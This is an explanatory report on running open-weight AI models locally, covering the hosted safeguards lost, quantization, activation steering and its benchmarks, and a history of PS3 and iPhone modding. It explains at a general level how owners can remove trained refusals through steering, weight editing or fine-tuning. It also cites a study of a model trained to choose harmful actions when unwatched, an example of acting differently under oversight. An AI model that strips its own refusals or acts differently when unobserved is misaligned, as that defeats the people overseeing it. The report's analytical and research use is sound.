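# Steering tools for open-weight models and the limits of safeguards on models people run themselves

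## What changes when a model runs on its user's own machine?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run, alter and copy. Most people instead use AI through a hosted service such as ChatGPT or Claude, where the model runs on a company's computers and users send it text over the internet. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot release open-weight models, as do American ones including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop. When a user runs a model on their own machine, the developer cannot see what the user asks, correct the model or take it back. The user can change how the model behaves, including whether it refuses requests.

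Developers who publish a model's weights usually keep the training data, and often the training code, to themselves, so open weights are not the same as open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Users don't need that description to run or alter a model.

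### Weights, activations and refusals

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers that run one after another. The larger model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion weights in 36 layers. When a user types a sentence, the software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of 2,880 numbers. Each layer uses its own weights to calculate changes to these lists, then adds them in. After the last layer, the model produces a score for each of the 201,088 tokens in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the most likely tokens, and the calculation runs again for the next one. The numbers calculated along the way are called activations. They change with the text, while the weights stay the same between requests.

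Training sets the weights in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and the resulting model will continue a dangerous request about as readily as a harmless one. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to refuse many kinds of requests, including those for illicit advice, through deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

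A refusal is therefore an output like any other. Post-training has shifted some of the same billions of numbers that store the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so that a refusal becomes the most probable continuation after certain requests. The file has no separate safety component that checks requests against a list. As another safeguard, OpenAI removed harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, from the pretraining text so that the model would not learn it.

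### One request, hosted and local

Suppose a user asks for a program that steals saved passwords from other people's browsers.

On a hosted service, each request comes from an account. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, advises businesses that build on them to store an ID with each call and to consider one for each user, so that they can trace a violation to a person. The request then goes through an input filter, usually a classifier, which is a model that only sorts text into categories. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to write malware, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's prompt to change the response, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the response. If the request passes this filter, the model may still refuse it. If the model complies, an output filter can block the answer before the user sees it.

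The exchange also leaves a record, and the provider's staff can search such records for patterns. Penalties range from a warning to loss of the account. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts between July and December 2024, and reversed about 1,500 bans in a period when it received about 36,000 appeals. It also revises its classifiers and usage policy based on how people use the models, so a trick that works now may later stop working.

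The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes this layering of a safety-trained model with filters and monitors as increasingly common. Developers combine safeguards because attackers still get past individual ones at a high rate, and if one fails, another may still stop the attack.

Now the same user loads an open-weight model into a program on a laptop and types the same request.

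| Safeguard on the hosted service | What becomes of it in a local copy |
|---|---|
| Account and user ID | Gone; the program needs no login |
| Input filter | Gone, unless the user installs one |
| Trained refusal | Still present, in the weights |
| Knowledge left out of training | Still missing, unless the user trains it in |
| Output filter | Gone, unless the user installs one |
| Logs and investigation | Gone; any log stays on the user's own disk |
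| Later corrections | Optional; the user can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal of access | Gone; there is no access to withdraw |

A model running on a user's laptop will probably still refuse to write a password-stealing program, at least at first. Only the safeguards that the developer put into the weights remain, and the user can modify those weights because they are stored on the user's own disk. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that a determined attacker could train the refusals away, and that the company could not add protections or revoke access after release.

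A model run locally can still have safeguards if the person who controls the machine wants them. OpenAI also warned businesses that they might need to rebuild the protections that surround its hosted models. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server, for example, can add filters that its clerks cannot remove.

A developer also cannot undo a release. Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier for casual users. But anyone who already has a copy can post it elsewhere.

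### How the models fit on ordinary computers

This matters mainly because running a model no longer takes a data centre, as it more or less did until March 2023. Meta's first LLaMA model depended on software written for Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). Then the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which he described at the time as the work of one evening. It is a runtime, the software that loads a model's weights and does the arithmetic. The software developer Simon Willison soon used it to run the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on a laptop from a 4-gigabyte file.

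The file was so small because of quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The memory a model needs follows almost entirely from two numbers:

memory in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters at 32 bits each takes 8 billion × 32 ÷ 8, or 32 billion bytes (32 GB). At 4.89 bits it takes 4.9 GB. A 4-bit number can have only 16 values, so quantization rounds every weight to one of a few levels. It also stores scale factors that small blocks of weights share, which is why the bits per weight rarely come to a whole number. In llama.cpp's *quantize*, the manual page for the project's compression tool, the maintainers give these sizes for Meta's Llama 3.1:

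| Parameters | At 32 bits per weight | At about 4.9 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 32.1 GB | 4.9 GB |
| 70 billion | 280.9 GB | 43.1 GB |
| 405 billion | 1,625.1 GB | 249.1 GB |

Developers mostly publish models at 16 bits per weight, so the usual download is about half the size listed in the middle column. Running a model also takes some memory beyond its weights, and longer conversations take more.

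Rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate, and the loss grows as the number of bits falls. It also makes the model faster, because the processor has fewer bytes to read for every token. In the llama.cpp maintainers' own test, the 8-billion-parameter model generated about 72 tokens a second at 4.89 bits and 29 at 16 bits.

The formula gives a close estimate for a model with mixed precision. OpenAI stored 114.7 billion of the larger gpt-oss model's weights at 4.25 bits each, which takes 60.9 GB. Counting the other 2.1 billion at 16 bits adds 4.2 GB. The total of 65.2 GB equals 60.7 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 GB), and OpenAI lists the file at 60.8 GiB. The model fits on a single 80 GB data-centre GPU. The smaller gpt-oss model, with 20.9 billion parameters, runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. Only 5.1 billion of the larger model's weights are used to compute any one token, but the selection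 changes from token to token, so in the simplest set-up all the model's weights have to be in memory.

Many local models are now distributed in a format called GGUF, a single file that holds both the weights and the information a runtime needs to use them. According to Hugging Face's *GGUF*, software can also expand such a file back to 32-bit numbers and train the model further. Expanding the file doesn't restore the precision lost in rounding, but it lets people modify a model even when they have only the compressed copy.

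Ollama, a program for people who do not want to set up a model by hand, downloads and starts one with a single command. The company counted 8.9 million developers using it each month in July 2026, double the January figure, according to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*. Some of that use runs on Ollama's own servers, which it rents out for models too big for a laptop.

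In March 2026 Gerganov cautioned that a local set-up depends on a chain of fragile parts from different developers, and that what a user sees is very probably still broken in some subtle way. By June, according to Willison, Gerganov was using a 27-billion-parameter model almost daily for small coding jobs. At 4.89 bits per weight, that model would need about 16.5 GB for its weights.

### How far behind are open models?

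On public benchmarks, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

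The lag has fluctuated more than it has shrunk. Among the flagship releases Raschka selected, it was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its own index to put the average for early 2026 at four months.

The short figure is somewhat uncertain. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so using one fixed set of tests across several years is misleading. The gap also depends on the skill. For cyber capabilities, which matter more than most for misuse, an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier,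 analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months.

The leading open-weight models do not fit on a laptop. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. At 4.89 bits per weight, it would take up about 1.7 terabytes, over a hundred times the memory of a 16 GB machine. Mozilla found that the best model able to run on a single server scored ten points below the top score on one widely used index, and the best model for a single GPU scored twenty-three points below it. Much of this gap closes over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched the frontier models of a year or less earlier.

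People also mostly download small models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those under 10 billion parameters accounted for roughly three quarters of downloads. Automated software tests inflate the counts for small models in particular, so their true share of use is probably lower. Still, a forecast about what people will do with altered models on their own machines should start from models of this size, which the three-month figure does not describe.

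### Why people run models themselves

Someone who runs a model locally pays no fee per request and keeps sensitive documents on their own hardware, but someone has to buy and maintain that hardware. Cost and privacy were developers' top reasons for choosing a model in a 2026 survey for Mozilla, in which 79% of developers said they used open models. The obstacle respondents named most often was high infrastructure or computing cost, at 27%, while 17% said open models performed too poorly. Respondents were less likely to have put an open model into production (51%) than a closed one (63%).

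Control is a third motive. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists the ability to audit a model, modify it and decide how it runs. Control can also mean being able to work offline. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model on a phone that has no signal. Researchers who have the weights can read a model's activations, probe it for flaws and adapt it to a language that no company serves. Almost none of this requires removing refusals, but it all depends on the same access that makes removing them possible.

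### Four ways to change what a model does

- Prompting changes the text the model receives, and leaves everything inside it alone.
- Steering alters the activations while the model runs, typically by adding a list of numbers that stands for a trait such as terseness.
- Weight editing calculates a change to the stored weights and applies it directly, without further training.
- Fine-tuning resumes training on new examples, and the training process finds the changes.

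Users of hosted models can prompt them, and some providers also sell fine-tuning on their own servers and under their own rules. Someone who has the weights can prompt, steer or fine-tune the model, or edit its weights, without anyone's permission. Steering, weight editing and fine-tuning can each be used for refusal removal, which means altering a model so that it rarely refuses. "Abliteration" is the community's name for one family of these methods. Steering lasts only as long as a program applies it, but editing or fine-tuning produces a new model file, which one skilled person can publish for thousands of people who couldn't make it themselves.

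For decades, a few people have worked out how to get past the makers' restrictions on game consoles, phones and routers, and many more have downloaded the result. Open models are in a similar position but still have a short record, which can be compared with the history of these devices to see how modification tools spread, what people use them for, and which responses to them work.

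## How does activation steering work, and what can it do that a prompt cannot?

Before steering a model toward a trait, someone has to find the change in its activations that goes with that trait. One way is to compare the model's activations with and without the trait. Another way, which takes more compute, is to train a second network that breaks activations down into parts.

### Finding a trait by contrast

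The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, a blog post from May 2026, explains the comparison with terseness as the trait. It takes four steps:

1. Write a hundred or so ordinary prompts, then make a second copy of each with the words "respond tersely" at the end.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for the terse set, average them for the plain set, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector.
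4. On any later request, multiply the vector by a strength factor and add it to the activations at that layer while the model writes its answer.

In symbols:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

h′ = h + a × v

Here h is the list of activations for one token, v is the steering vector and a is the strength. A negative value of a pushes the model towards long answers instead.

Suppose a model had only three activations per token, and someone recorded them for two questions, one about databases and one about internet addresses:

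| Question | With "respond tersely" | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 3, 2) |
| Internet addresses | (5, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Average | (4, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |

The steering vector is (4, 1, 1) − (1, 2, 1) = (3, −1, 0). In this example, the third number depends on the question's subject. Both copies of a question have the same subject, so the third number becomes 0 after subtraction.

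Now a new question comes in, and its activations are (1, 2, 4). At strength 1, steering changes them to (4, 1, 4). At strength 4 they become (13, −2, 4). Most language models rescale each list to a standard size before a layer uses it, so the proportions matter more than the raw values. Here are the same three lists, each rescaled to a length of 1:

| Strength | Activations | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
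| 0 | (1, 2, 4) | (0.22, 0.44, 0.87) |
| 1 | (4, 1, 4) | (0.70, 0.17, 0.70) |
| 4 | (13, −2, 4) | (0.95, −0.15, 0.29) |

At strength 4, the number for the subject is still 4, but its rescaled value has fallen from 0.87 to 0.29. The later layers therefore receive a strong signal to be terse and very little information about the question. The first number, 13, is also far above anything in the recorded examples, and the later layers were trained on few values that large.

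In a real model, steering too strongly can make the text incoherent. In *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, Theia Vogel made an honesty vector for a small open model and asked it what to tell the boss after oversleeping. The model recommended a frank apology at strength 2, but at strength 3 it repeatedly wrote that a global pandemic had caused a global pandemic.

A vector can also represent more than its label suggests. Vogel built the honesty vector from prompts about the model's own honesty, but adding it also had an unintended effect on how the model judged someone else. Asked whether a person who wanted to avoid prison had honest intentions, the model changed its answer from doubtful to favourable. A vector for self-awareness likewise turned out to be mixed with human emotion.

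### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

With the contrast method, someone has to think of a trait before looking for it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions. Researchers call each entry a feature, and they work out what it stands for only after training.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release by Alibaba's Qwen team, includes autoencoders for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. The dictionary for each layer has about 64,000 features, and the autoencoder can use at most 50 or 100 of them at a time, depending on the version. To find out what a feature means, researchers can compare how strongly it responds to two sets of examples, or give another language model the texts that activate it most and ask for a short description.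 Steering then uses the same formula as before, with the feature's direction in place of v.

Anthropic made activation steering famous in May 2024. Its researchers had found a feature in one of the Claude models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and they amplified it and let the public talk to the resulting model, Golden Gate Claude. Goedecke recalls that the model brought every sentence back to the bridge. Only Anthropic had the weights, so users could not choose which feature to amplify.

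Developers of open models have since published dictionaries for anyone to use. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covered every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In its demonstration, switching on a set of pirate features changes the model's reply from a statement that it has no feelings or preferences to one that it enjoys plundering for treasure. Qwen-Scope followed in May 2026 with 14 sets of autoencoders for seven Qwen models.

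The Qwen team's examples are closer to everyday use. One of its models sometimes slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked the features by how active they were in the faulty answer, found one for Chinese text near the top and suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English. In the second example, the team amplified a feature for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical style. Both are single cases, chosen to show the method working.

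Most individuals lack the resources to make such a dictionary. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2 and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. Downloading one is free, but it may not contain the trait someone wants. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites work by Paulo and Belrose, who trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and got different features. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that its interpretability team has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

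### From research code to DwarfStar 4

In 2023 steering was a technique for researchers. By Vogel's account, a first experiment on the old GPT-2-XL model appeared in May. In October a group including the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a longer study with its code. Vogel then wrote a small library that anyone who knew some Python could use to fit a vector in about a minute. The library used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction along which the paired activations differ most, instead of a plain average. Willison (2024), in *Representation Engineering*, called the vectors surprisingly easy to create and apply.

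Developers then added steering to the software people already used to run models. In llama.cpp, the runtime that first brought these models to laptops, a control vector is a list of steering vectors, one for each layer. In June 2024 the project added *cvector-generator*, a tool for making control vectors that works directly on the compressed model files people download. At first the tool used principal component analysis, and ten days later the developers added the plain average as an option.

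Few users seem to have taken up activation steering. In December 2024 someone posted *Feature Request* (2024) to the llama.cpp project, asking for a way to swap control vectors and change their strength while the program's server was running. The request was still open in May 2026, with two comments and four reactions, although more than 110,000 people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

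DwarfStar 4 brought steering to a larger audience that same month. The programmer known as antirez, who created the Redis database, wrote it. The first version ran only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on computers with 96 or 128 GB of memory, such as an expensive MacBook. The *DwarfStar 4* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows 7,106 stars on May 11, within days of the release. Most of the people who starred it had probably come for the model. In a post, antirez attributed the project's popularity to a nearly frontier-level model that could run at home, and reported using a local model for the first time for serious work that would normally go to Claude or GPT. The post also mentions that vector steering gives more freedom in using the model. DwarfStar's documentation describes the program as beta quality.

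The program comes with one worked example, for verbosity. According to *Directional Steering*, DS4's guide to this feature, the vector comes from 100 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for a brief answer and the other asking for the same information at length. DwarfStar modifies the formula above by measuring how much of the terse direction the activations already contain and scaling that part up or down, instead of adding a fixed amount.

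When asked why databases use indexes, the unsteered model wrote 136 words. Doubling the terse part cut the answer to 67 words. Removing it had little effect, giving 140 words, because the model was already writing at length. On a question the model normally answered in 44 words, reversing the terse part produced 171. Steering more strongly toward terseness made the model repeat itself on some prompts. These are checks on single prompts, so they show that the control works but not how reliably.

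### Switching a change on, or saving it

Steering doesn't change the model file, so the user can set the vector's strength for each request or turn it off. DwarfStar can also apply the vector to only part of a reply, such as the part after the model has finished reasoning. If the vector makes the model worse at arithmetic, turning it off restores the model's original ability.

Someone can also save a similar change into the weights. The altered model behaves differently in any program that can load it, and the person running it need not know what steering is. But the change is always on at the strength its maker chose, and any damage it did is always present too. Goedecke reports antirez's view that editing the weights can harm a model's abilities more than steering it at run time, because a user can apply steering only when it is needed. This follows from how the two methods work, but neither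 Goedecke nor antirez gives a measurement.

A steering vector is also tiny compared with its model. DwarfStar's file holds 4,096 four-byte numbers for each of 43 layers, or about 0.7 megabytes, while one of the project's versions of the model takes up 91 gigabytes. But a vector is of little use without the model it was made for and a program that can apply it.

### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

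Prompting works better than steering for most traits that researchers have tested. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the first large comparison, tested how well prompting, steering and fine-tuning could get each of 500 concepts into the answers of two small Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the team placed it before the user's request. For steering and fine-tuning, the team generated 144 training examples per concept.

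Another language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the request, and whether it read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. For example, a fluent answer that includes the concept but ignores the request scores zero.

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
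| LoReFT (a trained, more flexible edit to the activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages (the contrast method) | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Prompting also gained the most from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to almost 1.1 on the larger one, while the contrast method's score barely changed.

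The contrast method did much better when Wu and colleagues used it only to detect a concept. It scored 0.942 out of 1 at telling texts that contained the concept from those that didn't, the best result of any method. So the average difference does find a direction in the activations that reliably goes along with the concept, but adding more of that direction doesn't necessarily make the model produce the concept.

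Sparse autoencoders scored poorly partly because of how their features were labelled. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions they used tended to name particular words and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled the features with their own supervised method and got close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark. That is a large improvement, but LoRA still scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

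In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, a pattern that popular steering methods don't follow. They then trained a steering method to imitate the prompt's effect, varying the strength at each token. It did better than earlier steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

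AxBench, however, checks only whether answers miss the request or read badly. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and safety. It compared 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on the same two sizes of Gemma, and tested the adjustable ones at a range of strengths. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without also doing more damage overall. On the larger model, one version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, but with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures. Someone who wants the strongest possible effect may accept that loss.

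*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared steering with prompting on personality, sentiment and language features, each at three levels of detail. Steering matched and sometimes beat prompting at the coarsest level but fell well behind at the finer levels, while prompting scored about the same at all three. DwarfStar's guide likewise advises using steering for coarse changes of behaviour, topic or style.

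*From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompts, and less often with fine-tuning. AxBench and the tests by Yang and colleagues included fine-tuning, but only on small models. Prompting improved most on the larger Gemma, which gives little reason to expect steering to do better against it on today's stronger open models.

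### Lost abilities and unreliable vectors

Stronger steering disturbs the model's other behavior more. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that every increase in strength made answers less relevant to the request, whichever steering method they used. Some skills suffer more than others. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering models to judge an argument by its logical form, whether or not the conclusion is believable. Fluency held up at strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6 and dropped noticeably from 0.8. Scores on factual questions fell sharply, while scores on formal logic often held up better. This makes sense because the vector suppresses the content of the text, which factual questions depend on.

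In the same experiments, steering the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gave a score of 95.0 in English, against 98.6 for fine-tuning. Steering scored slightly higher than fine-tuning in other widely used languages (85.4 to 84.6) and lower in languages with little training text (65.3 to 70.1). So for a single, well-chosen reasoning habit, steering can come close to fine-tuning.

A vector can also behave differently on requests unlike those it was made from. Yang and colleagues built vectors from English examples and tried them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept usually still appeared, but the answers drifted further from the request and became less fluent. Someone testing only a few English prompts could easily miss this. When researchers make a vector from very little data, its effect depends heavily on which examples they choose. In *Do safety-relevant LLM steering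 vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, vectors trained the same way on different single prompts ranged from very effective to weak.

Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B for steering from the start, so every prediction passes through a layer of named concepts that users can turn up or down. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, reports tests with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and kept 84% of the original text quality. Nguyen doesn't compare steering with prompting, but written instructions would be a weak baseline because Steerling-8B is a base model, not trained to follow them.

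### What a prompt does not reach

Goedecke argues that prompts already do most of what people want from steering. Each word in a prompt also changes the activations, and a user can ask in words for something far more specific than one direction can express. For example, there is little point in making a verbosity vector when a user can ask for a longer answer.

Goedecke imagines more ambitious uses, such as a vector for intelligence, or one that stores knowledge of a large codebase so that the model needn't read it every time. Such a vector would probably have to contain almost as much information as the model's own weights, and finding it would amount to training a better model. Companies that make models rarely steer them because they can train in the behaviour they want. Their customers can't steer the models because they have no access to the activations, and Goedecke thinks that until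 recently open models weren't good enough to be worth steering.

The argument about language is strong, and the benchmarks support it. Steering does have some advantages over a prompt, though.

- **Strength.** A user can set it by degrees. Vogel subtracted the honesty vector from the model that had overslept. At strength 0.3 it described the party as a social gathering that ran late, at 1.5 it invented a work event, and at 2 it told the boss that the sky was green. It is hard to write three prompts that differ by just that much.
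- **Persistence.** A steering vector acts on every token, so later text in a conversation can't tell the model to ignore it. Vogel gave a model a weak instruction to discuss only cars, then asked it for the seventh planet, claiming that the question was about cars. The prompted model answered (wrongly, with Saturn). With a car-dealership vector added, it described the seventh car in its stock. A business could use this to keep a chatbot on its subject, but the example also shows a model inventing a car.
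- **Combination.** Steering can add to a written instruction. In experiments on four models, Stolfo and Nushi and their co-authors got models to follow constraints that the prompt didn't mention, and to follow written ones more closely. They could also apply several at once.

The main reply to Goedecke came from readers, including antirez, who pointed out that a prompt often can't override behaviour that comes from training. Goedecke added this to the post. Developers have worked hard to make certain habits hold up against anything a user might type, but steering acts directly on the activations and can alter traits such as refusal.

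AxBench and the newer benchmarks provide little evidence of what steering can do that a prompt cannot, because they mostly test traits that a model readily adopts when asked, where prompting has its best chance. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* tests a harder case, a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to choose harmful actions in fictional scenarios, but only when the text implied that nobody was watching. Subtracting the best vector made the model switch to the harmless action in 83.4% of the scenarios where it had chosen the harmful one. That vector came from a single prompt on which the model behaved well, without any examples of it misbehaving.

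The same paper acknowledges that steering may offer little for ordinary tasks. It cites a Google DeepMind test on Gemini 1.5 in which optimised steering vectors no longer beat prompting at making the model's answers more truthful.

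## How did modification tools spread among owners of consoles, phones and routers?

Modding means changing a device one owns in ways its maker did not intend. Game consoles, phones and home routers are computers, but their makers usually limit which programs they run. Experts were the first to get around those limits on Sony's PlayStation 3, Apple's iPhone and a Linksys router. Tools later let ordinary owners do the same, though this happened at very different speeds for the three devices.

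Modders call programs that hobbyists write for a closed device "homebrew". Custom firmware replaces a device's built-in software. A device jailbreak removes a phone's or console's restrictions on what software it can run.

### The PlayStation 3 loses Linux

When Sony launched the PlayStation 3 (PS3) in November 2006, owners could install Linux, a free operating system, through an option called "Install Other OS". Steil (2010), in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, notes that Sony sponsored the adaptation of Linux to the console. A supervising layer of software called a hypervisor blocked Linux from using some features, including 3D graphics.

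Sony left the option out of a slimmer PS3 in September 2009. In January 2010 George Hotz, a hacker already known for breaking into the iPhone, got control of the hypervisor on an older model. The attack needed awkward extra hardware and often failed, and it did not lead to a tool for ordinary owners.

On March 28, 2010, Sony gave four days' notice of an update that would disable Linux on older consoles that people already owned. PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) cites "security concerns". Owners could decline the update, but they would then lose access to online play and to any new game or film disc that required it. The post drew more than 7,400 comments, some from people who had bought the console partly for Linux.

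### From a $170 dongle to a free download

The first PS3 modification tool for ordinary owners was a commercial product called PSJailbreak, a USB device that let the console run unapproved software, including copied games. An Australian shop, OzModChips, began taking orders for it in August 2010. CIO's *Hackers claim jailbreak victory PS3 USB key* gives a price of $169.99. The device took control of only the system software that runs games, not the hypervisor or the security processor. This was enough for piracy because neither of those checked whether a game had been copied to the hard drive.

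Sony went to court within days, and on August 26 an Australian judge temporarily barred four alleged distributors from selling the dongle, according to IP Whiteboard's *Court puts a temporary stop on PS3 jailbreak* (2010), a law firm's note on the case. By September 1 hobbyists had published PSGroove, a free program that did much the same thing as the dongle. The Register's *Open source PS3 hack code posted* (2010) describes it as a tool for homebrew that would not play pirated games. Using it took some skill, since users had to compile the code themselves, and it required a particular type of USB hardware.

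The court made its ban permanent on September 3. HITB's *Aussie court upholds ban on PSJailbreak dongle* (2010) reports that by September 6 other hackers had changed PSGroove to play pirated games. In less than three weeks, a $170 product had become free software that anyone could copy and alter, but the court's order applied only to the product.

Sony fixed the flaw with an update. Modders then copied a device that Sony's repair centres used, which let them reinstall the older, vulnerable firmware.

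### The signing flaw and the published key

On December 29, 2010, a group of hobbyists called fail0verflow presented a serious flaw in the PS3's security at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hacker conference in Berlin. Sony used a private key to add a digital signature to every program it approved for the PS3. The console contained only the matching key for checking signatures, so nobody could find the private key by taking a console apart. The signing method requires a new random secret number for each signature, but Sony used the same number every time, so anyone with two signatures could calculate the private key.

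*Console Hacking 2010*, a talk by bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), went through the PS3's protections one by one and marked almost all of them as broken. The group had calculated several keys but did not publish them. In an online post that Sony later quoted in court, one member put this down to fear of legal trouble and added, "we told people exactly how to calculate them, and they did."

Hotz used the group's method to get the key for an early stage of the PS3's start-up process, which Sony could not replace on consoles it had already sold. He published the key on January 2, 2011, followed by modified firmware on January 8 and tools for signing one's own programs on January 9. Sony Computer Entertainment America's *Plaintiff's Ex Parte Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2011) gives these dates and quotes a news article from that week about the first pirated game running on a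 PS3 without a dongle or other added hardware.

Firmware that an ordinary owner could install came out ten days after the conference talk. Hotz had told the BBC on January 6 that he hated that the work enabled piracy. Members of fail0verflow said in an interview, which Sony also quoted, that they expected his release "to make piracy easier without accomplishing anything intrinsically useful".

### What Sony got from its lawsuit

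Sony sued Hotz and the alleged members of fail0verflow on January 11, 2011. Sony relied mainly on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law against breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, and on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. Hotz denied the allegations and argued that a California court had no authority over him because he lived in New Jersey.

Hotz took the key and the links to the tools off his website the same day, according to a declaration by Bricker, one of Sony's lawyers. They had been up for nine days at most. The court issued a restraining order on January 27 and a preliminary injunction on February 28. *Sony, Hotz Settle PS3 Hacking Lawsuit* (Graft, 2011) reports that the court also let Sony impound Hotz's hard drives and subpoena records from PayPal, Twitter, Google and his web host. One of the subpoenas allowed Sony to get the IP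 addresses of people who had only visited the site.

Sony and Hotz settled on March 31 and announced the settlement on April 11. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Judgment Upon Consent and Permanent Injunction* (2011) permanently bars Hotz from breaking the protections on any Sony product or distributing tools for doing so. Each violation would cost him $10,000, with a cap of $250,000 for violations that involve distributing tools. The judgment set no damages for his past conduct, and the rest of the settlement stayed confidential. Sony dropped its claims against the alleged fail0verflow members.

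Because the case settled, no court decided whether Hotz had broken the law. JOLT Digest's *Sony Computer Entm't Am. v. Hotz* reports the magazine PC World's criticism that the injunction could achieve little because other websites already had the material. It also reports a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the terms kept Hotz from sharing information he had obtained legally. The hacker collective Anonymous attacked Sony's servers to protest the suit, and Sony confirmed that Hotz was not involved.

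Sony's lawsuit stopped one skilled person from working on its products, but it came too late to stop the key from spreading. The key was a short string of characters that anyone could copy into a message.

### The iPhone, 2007 to 2013

When Apple began selling the iPhone on June 29, 2007, owners could not install programs from other developers. Steil dates the first break to eleven days later and gives two motives, homebrew and removing the SIM lock that tied the phone to one mobile carrier. By the end of October, less than four months after the first break, owners with no technical skill could jailbreak the phone by opening a website called JailbreakMe in its browser.

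In February 2008, about five months before Apple opened its App Store, the programmer Jay Freeman released Cydia, which let owners of jailbroken iPhones browse and install programs that Apple did not allow. It grew into a store with free and paid items. After Cydia's release, a few people found holes in Apple's software and built jailbreak tools that exploited them, while Cydia gave phone owners a reason to use those tools.

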